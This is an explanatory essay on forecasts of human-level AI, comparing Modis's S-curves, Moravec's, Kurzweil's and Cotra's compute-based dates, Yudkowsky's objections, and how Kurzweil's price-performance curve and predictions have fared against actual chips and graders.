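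Even if Modis were right about the ceiling, it might not change the date of human-level AI. In 2006 he took Kurzweil's projection for supercomputers in 2045, $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations per second, and allowed for less than a hundredfold growth after that. This contradicts Kurzweil's forecast of an eventual $10^{50}$, but $6 \times 10^{23}$ is already 60 million times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. Modis also doubted that the trend would last until 2045, but the ceiling could not be his reason.

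### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

In the logistic equation, the ceiling $M$ appears only in the term $X/M$. While $X is much smaller than $M$, this term is close to zero and the data contain almost no information about $M$, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out. For example, two S-curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 can begin along the same exponential. When that exponential reaches 1, the first curve is at 0.990 and the second at 0.999, a difference of less than 1 percent.

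Modis himself provided an example of this. He fitted one S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009 and found a ceiling of about 9 billion people. He fitted another to the years 0 to 2000 and found a ceiling of 1,750 billion, which the world would reach around the year 2700. He estimated from simulations that the larger number could be off by up to 75 percent in either direction. Even the low end of that range is almost fifty times the ceiling from the first fit. The error estimate assumes that the data follow a single S-curve, and this assumption was the real source of uncertainty.

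A forecaster can sometimes estimate a ceiling from physics instead of fitting a curve, as Ho and colleagues did for the energy efficiency of silicon chips. But such an estimate applies to only one kind of hardware.

### Chains of S-curves

Kurzweil's answer to Modis is that one S-curve follows another, as chips followed separate transistors. If each method improves performance by a factor $F$ before it runs out, and each lasts for a time $D$, then performance after a time $t$ has grown by about

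$$F^{\,t/D}$$

This growth is exponential as long as $F$ and $D$ stay the same. For growth to accelerate, as Kurzweil claims, each method must bring a larger improvement than the last or reach its limit sooner.

Modis replied that a chain of S-curves has an envelope, a larger S-curve that also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Both processes ended because there was little left to discover or build. Computing must also have an envelope if physics limits it, but the envelope's ceiling is as hard to estimate from early data as that of any other S-curve.

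Modis thought he could avoid this problem by looking at how long each method or product lasts. In his model, the small S-curves are longest near the middle of the envelope and become shorter toward the end. If the computers that a dockworker loads onto trucks change their names three times as often as before, Modis wrote, the underlying technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Kurzweil also observes that new methods replace old ones faster and faster, but he takes this as a sign of acceleration. Shorter life cycles therefore cannot settle the dispute unless one already knows which theory is right.

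Modis applied the method to Microsoft Windows in 2012. Windows XP had lasted more than five years before its successor appeared, and the next two versions each lasted a little over half as long. He concluded that Windows was between 69 and 80 percent exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s. But the life cycles did not keep shrinking. Windows 10 came out in 2015 and Windows 11 in 2021, so Windows 10 had a longer run than XP.

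He made a better point about the gaps between S-curves. A new method is not always ready when the old one levels off, and he expected chips and PC operating systems to go through a lull of about twenty years before a new series of improvements began around 2030. General-purpose processors did slow down badly, but AI had no such lull because GPUs were already improving quickly by then.

US oil production, one of Modis's model cases, is another example of a new curve starting where an old one seemed to end. He had found that a logistic curve fit the total oil extracted since 1859 very well. Drillers then learned to extract oil from shale, and annual production more than doubled between 2011 and 2024.

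### How Modis's other forecasts turned out

Modis's method has had successes. When many people feared an AIDS catastrophe, he used data up to 1988 to forecast that the disease would level off at 2.3 percent of all US deaths. The share stopped rising near that level by 1995.

His forecast for the internet failed. In the 2012 chapter he wrote that the share of people online had reached its ceiling of 72 percent in the United States and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. He predicted that in the rest of the world it would climb from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years, and that growth there would resume after a long pause.

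By 2022 about 5.3 billion of the world's 8 billion people were online, according to the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union. Even if all 780 million inhabitants of the United States and the European Union were among them, 4.5 billion of the 7.2 billion people elsewhere, or 63 percent, were also online. This is almost twice the ceiling Modis had forecast.

In the same chapter he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eight-fold from its 2012 level. He based the factor on Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips, each doubling the number, rather than on a fitted curve. In 2006 Modis had used an earlier remark by Moore, about five generations, to set a limit of 32-fold.

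Modis was writing about Intel's processors, but Intel has mostly stopped publishing transistor counts, so NVIDIA's chips make a better comparison. The largest in 2012 had 7.1 billion transistors, and eight times that is 57 billion. The H100 passed that in 2022 with 80 billion, and each Rubin die has 24 times as many as the 2012 chip. Modis was right that growth would slow, since transistors per die doubled only about every three years over this period. But his ceiling would have ruled out the chips that developers now use to train AI.

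## How is a computing trend turned into a date?

To turn a computing trend into a date, a forecaster estimates how much computing power human-level AI needs, counts the doublings between present machines and that amount, and multiplies by the doubling time. Kurzweil's date of 2029 depends less on this calculation than on a guess about software. For his date of 2045, price-performance would have to double about every six months, more than three times as fast as it has recently. As a formula,

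$$\text{date} = t_0 + d \cdot \log_2\frac{R}{A}$$

where $R$ is the required computing power, $A$ is what a chosen sum of money buys in the year $t_0$, and $d$ is the doubling time. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in $R$ adds or removes only 3.3 doublings. An error in $d$ stretches or shrinks the entire wait.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated $R$ from the retina, one of the best-understood pieces of nerve tissue. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes

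$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which brings the total to $10^{14}$. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by neuron count instead and arrived at $10^{13}$. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, as he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). But a neuron with ten times the volume doesn't necessarily compute ten times as much.

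Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running about $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. A tenth or a hundredth would have been just as plausible, so the comparison does little to confirm the estimate. Chess programs on phones have since beaten grandmasters with far less computing power than Deep Blue.

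### Moravec's dates

Moravec changed his forecast several times, largely because he changed his mind about who would pay. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo program could reach a trillion ($10^{12}$) operations per second, his estimate for the brain at the time, in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s no such project was in sight, and he hoped for a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years. In the 1988 book he expected a 10,000-dollar computer to reach $10^{13}$ operations per second by 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he forecast that home computers costing about 1,000 dollars would reach $10^{14}$ before 2030.

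He chose that price because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only if they cost less than people. By his estimate, the largest computers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he doubted that anyone would use one just to imitate a single person. For the price to fall from 20 million dollars to 1,000 dollars, computing power per dollar must double 14 times, so this assumption affects the date as much as a 20,000-fold error in the brain estimate.

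That assumption was wrong. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on computers because a single trained model can serve millions of customers. Moravec had described this reason himself, expecting manufacturers to train programs on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own, then copy the result into every robot.

His hardware forecasts have held up well. Several supercomputers had passed $10^{13}$ operations per second by the early 2000s, ahead of the 2010 date that Yudkowsky attributes to the 1988 book. In 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. NVIDIA's V100, a graphics chip that performs about $10^{14}$ operations per second, cost about 10,000 dollars in 2020. If performance per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years, that much computing power would cost 1,000 dollars in 2027 or 2028.

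Moravec also thought that a machine needs memory in proportion to its speed, which for the brain came to 100 terabytes. The V100 has at most 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less.

No AI matched people when the first supercomputers passed Moravec's threshold, and he had not always expected one to do so immediately. In *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that computers with $10^{14}$ instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, twenty years after he expected them in homes.

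### How much does the brain compute?

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity from the connections between its neurons. He multiplied $10^{11}$ neurons by $10^3$ connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. He called this conservatively high, and it is, because a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second and most fire much more slowly. By 2005 he was using $10^{16}$.

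The most careful estimate is in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He gave the most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's signaling closely enough to reproduce its abilities. These ranged from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). He gave less weight to Moravec's approach of scaling up from one part of the brain.

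He also looked for an upper bound based on the brain's energy use. By Landauer's principle, a brain that runs on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform no more than that many operations per second.

Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. His figures estimate how much computing power would be enough, and the minimum could be lower because a program need not work the way a brain does.

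Copying a particular brain in detail would take more computing power. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, lists estimates that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2008. The table shows how far each figure shifts a date from the one given by Carlsmith's $10^{15}$, if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI found for recent AI chips.

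| Estimate | Operations per second | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | $10^{13}$ | 11 years earlier |
| Moravec, 1998 | $10^{14}$ | 6 years earlier |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | $10^{15}$ | none |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $10^{16}$ | 6 years later |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | 7 years later |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, copying the pulses of neurons | $10^{18}$ | 17 years later |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, copying electrical activity inside neurons | $10^{22}$ | 40 years later |
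| Sandberg and Bostrom, copying chemistry as well | $10^{25}$ | 56 years later |

Kurzweil wrote that changing the estimate of the brain's computing capacity by orders of magnitude moves the date by only a few years. On his own steep curve, raising the estimate a thousandfold delays the point at which $1,000 buys that capacity by eight and a half years. But a thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so if each doubling takes 1.7 years, the delay is 17 years.

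The choice of trend can change the date even more than the estimate of the brain's computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough computing power for each of their three levels of detail. They got 2042, 2068 and 2087 by extrapolating from ordinary computers, and 2019, 2033 and 2044 by extrapolating from supercomputers.

### How Kurzweil got 2029

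On the fitted curve from Kurzweil's 2001 essay, a thousand dollars buys the computing power of one brain around 2023. He expected supercomputers to reach that level by 2010. He therefore expected the hardware well before 2029, and the later date depends on software.

Kurzweil's main plan for the software was to copy the design of the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument from his 2005 book. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, the databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and researchers quickly turned new data into working models. Kurzweil concluded that computers would have both the hardware and the software to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s.

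Something that doubles every year grows 17-million-fold between 2005 and 2029. But the argument includes no estimate of how much scanning data would be enough, and a date cannot be calculated from a growth rate without a threshold. AI Impacts similarly objected that Kurzweil never expressed software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially.

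Developers have since built capable AI mostly by training neural networks on text, with little help from brain scans. Kurzweil suggested something similar in 2001, that computers could learn by reading all of the world's literature. Human-level AI could therefore arrive close to 2029 even though his main argument for the date was poor.

### How Kurzweil got 2045

For the singularity, Kurzweil compared the computers that the world produces in a year with all human brains together. Ten billion brains at $10^{16}$ calculations per second (cps) each make $10^{26}$ cps. He expected a thousand dollars to buy $10^{17}$ cps in the early 2030s, and he expected the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030. A year's production would then be

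$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{3}} \times 10^{17} = 10^{26} \text{ cps}$$

which equals all human brains. Kurzweil did not consider this a singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s he expected a thousand dollars to buy $10^{26}$ cps. A trillion dollars would then buy $10^{35}$ cps, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and this was his singularity.

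Going from $10^{17}$ to $10^{26}$ cps per thousand dollars takes 30 doublings. If the first figure is reached in 2031 and the second in 2045, each doubling takes less than six months. Kurzweil's fitted curve rises more slowly, with a doubling time of eight to ten months in those years, and takes almost 23 years to cover the whole increase.

The discrepancy may come from Kurzweil's starting point. AI Impacts reports that he gave a range of $10^{26}$ to $10^{29}$ cps for the computing capacity produced in the early 2030s. At the upper end, a thousand dollars buys $10^{20}$ cps and 20 doublings remain. Fitting them into 14 years requires a doubling every 8.4 months, which is close to his curve. But computers produced in the early 2030s would then already have a thousand times the capacity of all human brains.

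The billion-fold requirement is the weakest part of the derivation. As AI Impacts points out, Kurzweil gave no reason why a profound disruption should begin at that level instead of in the early 2030s, although the number might serve as an upper bound. The table shows how the date changes with other multiples, assuming that the computing power produced each year matches that of all human brains in 2031, as Kurzweil expected, and that spending stays at a trillion dollars.

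| Required multiple of all human brains | Doubling every 6 months | Every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 2036 | 2048 | 2056 |
| A million | 2041 | 2065 | 2081 |
| A billion | 2046 | 2082 | 2106 |

At 1.7 years per doubling, Kurzweil's last step takes 51 years instead of 14. More spending could not make up the difference. The world economy produces somewhat more than 100 trillion dollars a year, and spending all of it on computers would be a hundredfold increase, which would save only 11 years.

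Two smaller objections from AI Impacts are also correct. Kurzweil argued that machines would be better than brains because they are more accurate and can always run at full capacity, but a machine with these advantages is not necessarily better overall. He also compared one year's production of computers with the total stock of brains. This second mistake hardly matters, because if computers last five years and production doubles every 1.7 years, the stock is about twice the yearly production, or one doubling more.

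Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI applies here too. Yudkowsky recalls that when he raised it at a talk around 2004, Kurzweil answered that the AIs' faster research would keep Moore's law on track. This is possible if chips become harder to improve at the same rate as researchers become faster, but Kurzweil's calculation includes neither effect.

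### Cotra's biological anchors

Matching the brain's speed is enough to run a humanlike AI, but training it first takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that takes about $10^{10}$ operations to classify a picture but took about $10^{19}$ to train.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy, therefore asked instead when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimates of the computation needed to train such a model with 2020 methods are known as biological anchors. The table gives Epoch AI's summary of them.

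| Anchor | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
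| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The lifetime anchor is close to the older method. At Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in 32 years. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She was right that $10^{24}$ is too low, since Google's language model PaLM passed it in 2022 without transforming the world. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about $10^{21}$ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a tiny worm.

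The three brain-sized networks have 65 percent of the weight. Their training compute is roughly

$$C = F \times N \times H$$

where $F$ is the number of operations the model needs to process one second's worth of human experience, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $H$ is the length of an example in seconds, which Cotra called the effective horizon. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For guessing the next word in a sentence a second might be enough, while for running a company it might take years. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and named this as her largest source of uncertainty.

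She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. She assumed that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, that better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. She estimated an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

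### Yudkowsky's objection

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argued that no such forecast can work, whichever biological quantity it starts from. The essay is a dialogue, and Yudkowsky invented most of his opponents' lines. He argued that the date depends on the available computing power, researchers' knowledge of how to build minds, and the computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, so the available hardware will eventually be enough, but nobody can tell when.

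Yudkowsky drew an analogy with energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is useless, and he thought the same was true of computation.

He was confident that a mind could need less computation than a brain does. A fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but a thousand slow ones cannot always replace it, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Neurons are slow, so evolution had to use huge numbers of them even for tasks that a chip could do in sequence with less computation.

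Yudkowsky also doubted that one can treat better algorithms as steadily reducing the computation a task needs. If they halve the requirement every two or three years, he argued, the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He considered this absurd because nobody in 2006 knew how to train networks with many layers.

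Cotra had anticipated part of the objection in her report. She wrote that by the time developers can afford the brute-force route, someone will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, her dates are a rough upper limit, and a new method could only make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky replied that even an upper limit assumes the brute-force route works. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop bringing improvements not far beyond GPT-3's level.

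Yudkowsky was right about the brain's speed, since computers passed the most plausible estimates of it years before AI became very capable. But the energy analogy goes too far, because a computer's power supply has little to do with how capable a program is, whereas models kept improving as developers trained them with more computation. His guess about GPT-3 was too pessimistic, although developers have since added new training methods too.

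### What went wrong with Cotra's forecast

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and concluded that Cotra had gotten most of it right. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Her large error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, when later data from Epoch AI put the figure at about 200 percent.

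Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could aim directly at the narrow task in the study. Later work found that progress is faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

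Counting hardware, spending and algorithms together, Alexander compares an expected 3.6-fold improvement per year with an actual 10.7-fold one. Training GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is $3 \times 10^{34}$. Closing that gap takes about 21 years at the expected rate and 11 years at the actual one, which means 2041 or 2031. (Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.)

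John Crox did the calculation more thoroughly in 2025. He put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, which lets AI speed up its own development, and the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander thinks this was wrong about Moore's law but right that one or two rough guesses determined the result. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had warned that Cotra was too confident because she used single values instead of ranges for price trends and algorithmic progress. His criticism was justified, since she gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

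Alexander sides partly with Cotra and partly with Yudkowsky in their dispute. AI has so far advanced through the measurable growth that Cotra relied on, without the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come before 2050, either because present methods would succeed early or because researchers would find better ones, and Alexander considers that reasoning basically sound.

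In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. In December 2025, Yudkowsky asked readers of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* to check his belief that Open Philanthropy and its allies had let bad timelines, such as Cotra's 30-year median, control their funding.

Some newer forecasts do not start from the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The model bases the required computation on measurements of how long a programming task AI systems can complete.

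### Do forecasters choose convenient dates?

Critics have also suspected that dates for human-level AI reflect the forecaster more than the evidence. Yudkowsky cites a rule from the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2050 fits the rule exactly, as does Vinge's 1993 statement that the technology for superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Cotra's defenders answered that "a few decades" was a good forecast in 1988 if AI does arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Platt's rule also implies that the date moves later as time passes, but Kurzweil still gave 2029 in his 2024 book.

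According to the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive in the last years they can hope to be alive. Brooks recalls that Pattie Maes, a colleague at MIT, collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy, and the two matched. Kevin Kelly turned the observation into a law and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, but his evidence was anecdotal.

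Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea in 2012 on 95 predictions about AI and could not confirm it. Many of the predicted dates were well before or well after the predictor's expected death. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so his dates do not fit the age of seventy either. They might fit Kelly's looser version, because Kurzweil expects medicine to extend his life greatly, but almost any date would fit for someone with that expectation.

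## How well have the computing forecasts held up?

Computing has become cheaper far more slowly than Kurzweil's 2001 curve predicted. In 2023 a thousand dollars bought roughly a hundredth of the computing power he had forecast, so hardware was about six years behind his schedule. Volunteers who graded his broader predictions judged fewer than half of them true. His date of 2029 for human-level AI has held up much better, because it depended less on the curve than he has suggested.

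### The 2001 curve and actual chips

Kurzweil's formula gives $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ cps per thousand dollars for 2023 and $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ for 2026, a doubling about every eleven months. For comparison, NVIDIA's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and cost about 30,600 dollars in 2023. A thousand dollars' worth of H100 therefore performs

$$\frac{989 \times 10^{12}}{30.6} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{13} \text{ operations per second}$$

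The curve is 330 times higher than the H100's level, or 2.5 powers of ten. It had reached that level by the start of 2015, so the chip came eight years later than forecast.

The next table makes the same comparison for other chips. The figures for the two gaming cards and the H100 come from the post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, with two corrections. The post labels the gaming cards' 32-bit speeds as 8-bit, and it doubles the H100's speed by assuming sparsity. The figures for 2024 and 2025 follow from Epoch AI's price data.

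| Chip | Number format | Operations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall | Powers of ten | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 (2022) | 32-bit | $5.2 \times 10^{13}$ | 100-fold | 2.0 | 6 |
| AMD RX 7600 (2023) | 32-bit | $8.0 \times 10^{13}$ | 135-fold | 2.1 | 7 |
| NVIDIA H100 (2023) | 16-bit | $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ | 330-fold | 2.5 | 8 |
| NVIDIA H100 (2023) | 8-bit | $6.5 \times 10^{13}$ | 170-fold | 2.2 | 7 |
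| Google TPU v5e (2023) | 8-bit | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 80-fold | 1.9 | 6 |
| Google TPU v6e (2024) | 8-bit | $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ | 50-fold | 1.7 | 5 |
| NVIDIA GB300 (2025) | 16-bit | $6 \times 10^{13}$ | 800-fold | 2.9 | 9 |
| NVIDIA GB300 (2025) | 4-bit | $3.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 140-fold | 2.1 | 7 |

The figure for the TPU v5e comes from Kurzweil himself. The price-performance chart in his 2024 book ends with this chip, at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, as he says in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) also concludes that his data fall two orders of magnitude short of his forecast. Google did not sell the chip, so its price is an estimate. Kurzweil's figure implies a price of about $3,000. The post on price-performance estimates $4,730, which would make the shortfall 130-fold.

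In a later talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil added a new NVIDIA chip at half a trillion calculations per second. If that figure is also per dollar, the curve's value for 2024 was still about 46 times higher.

Two further adjustments roughly cancel each other out. Inflation makes the shortfall smaller, because Kurzweil's $1,000 was worth about $1,700 in 2023 dollars. Including the rest of the computer makes it larger, because his 49 machines were complete computers, whereas these prices cover only a chip or card, and the other parts can easily double the cost.

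Counting the GB300's 4-bit operations instead of its 16-bit ones reduces the shortfall from 2.9 powers of ten to 2.1 and shortens the delay by two and a half years, but the forecast is still wrong. The short formats are the fairer test of Kurzweil's forecast, since he assumed the simple operations of a neural network for his values from 2000 onward.

Kurzweil expected neural-network operations to be 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. If they had been, the 2023 gaming card's $8 \times 10^{13}$ conventional operations would have corresponded to $8 \times 10^{15}$ neural-network operations, almost exactly on the curve. The actual saving was much smaller. Even at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, the TPU v6e performs fewer than six times as many 8-bit operations per dollar as the gaming card performs 32-bit operations.

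Hardware was still on schedule in 2009. The curve gives $6 \times 10^{11}$ cps for that year, and Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, described a thousand-dollar PC with a graphics card that peaked at $9 \times 10^{11}$. He called the growth of price-performance "perfectly smooth" and doubly exponential. Over the next 14 years the curve rises 18,000-fold, which requires a doubling every year, but the price-performance of graphics chips doubled only every two to two and a half years. By Epoch AI's figures, NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 was already a factor of 27 below the curve in 16-bit arithmetic.

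The gap is still growing. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, it will be about a thousandfold by 2030 even in 4-bit arithmetic.

### The scorecards for 2009 and 2019

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made hundreds of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade them. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes the test of the 2009 predictions, which used 172 statements and a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people took part, and a second group volunteered through the website Youtopia. In 2020, another 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019.

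| Graders | Predictions for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's own assessment was much more favorable. He counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 of them entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", which together make 86 percent. He rated 17 partially correct and three wrong.

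Part of the difference comes from how he treated lateness. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or a few years, which he considered close enough because his book made forecasts by decade. He had predicted that supercomputers would reach 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009. The machine he cited as already running had a twentieth of that speed, but IBM was building one that would reach the target in 2012.

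Kurzweil also read his own predictions generously. He marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, because people carried phones and music players in their pockets. For his prediction that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies, he counted the separate processors inside each device. The volunteers had less reason to be generous, and some may not have known what was already on sale. Kurzweil's complaint that critics pick out his failures does not apply to them, because they graded the whole list.

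The percentages also depend on how one divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true, so one bad forecast counts as one miss and one hit.

It is unclear whether 42 percent is a good score, because nobody has established what an informed person would have scored by guessing. However, many of the predictions were specific, and Armstrong considered even 30 percent much better than chance. The fall to 24 percent is more informative, because both sets of predictions came from the same book and Armstrong's volunteers used similar methods to grade them. *Halfway to the Singularity* argues that many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, and that Kurzweil was therefore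 right about the direction but too optimistic about the pace. That is plausible, but Armstrong's volunteers did not regrade the old predictions.

The failures were concentrated in certain areas. The graders unanimously rejected several predictions about virtual reality, such as fully convincing artificial touch. A commenter under Armstrong's post noted that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, including a switch to carbon nanotube chips, but had done much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation, for example, became good enough for everyday use shortly before 2019. If the hardware curve were the reliable part of his method, one would expect his hardware predictions to have held up better than his software predictions.

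### Wright's law

Kurzweil's curve makes progress a function of the date. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936, that the cost of a product falls with the total number ever made. If $x$ is cumulative production and $c$ the cost per unit, then

$$c = c_1\, x^{-w}$$

Every doubling of $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$. If $w = 0.32$, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, and ten doublings cut it by 89 percent.

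Wright's law and Moore's law usually make the same prediction. If cumulative production $x$ grows exponentially, $x = e^{gt}$, then under Wright's law cost is $c = c_1 e^{-wgt}$, which also falls exponentially with time. In 2013, Béla Nagy and co-authors tested several such rules on past data from dozens of technologies. They found that Wright's law forecast best but that Moore's was "not far behind", as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule is too optimistic, the other usually is too, by a similar amount. Switching to Wright's law would therefore probably not have prevented a large error.

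The rules give different forecasts when production suddenly speeds up or slows down. Epoch AI's data show that quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about 4 billion dollars at the start of 2023 to 60 billion at the end of 2025. Under Wright's law, this boom should make costs fall faster. But price-performance has improved only slightly faster than before, and much of that came from shorter number formats. This is weak evidence against Wright's law, because chipmakers also learn from the phone and PC chips they have been making for decades. The boom has raised the cumulative production of all these chips much less than that of AI chips alone.

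Wright's law also has diminishing returns, which Kurzweil's model lacks. Each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as many units as the one before but lowers unit cost by the same percentage.

### How large an error to expect

Kurzweil drew a single line with no margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the margin should be. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

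$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is that year's surprise, with standard deviation $K$. In a random walk the surprises add up, so a bad year permanently shifts the path, whereas with an ordinary trend line the cost is expected to return to the line.

For a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, based on $m$ past yearly changes, the variance of the error is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[(1+\theta)^2 A - 2\theta\left(1 + \frac{A}{m}\right)\right], \qquad A = \tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

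In $A$, the $\tau$ term comes from accumulated surprises, and the $\tau^2/m$ term comes from misjudging the average rate, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. The parameter $\theta$ describes how much of a surprise carries over into the following year.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from beer to DNA sequencing. For each past year, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The model with $\theta = 0.63$ matched the sizes of the errors in more than 6,000 such forecasts.

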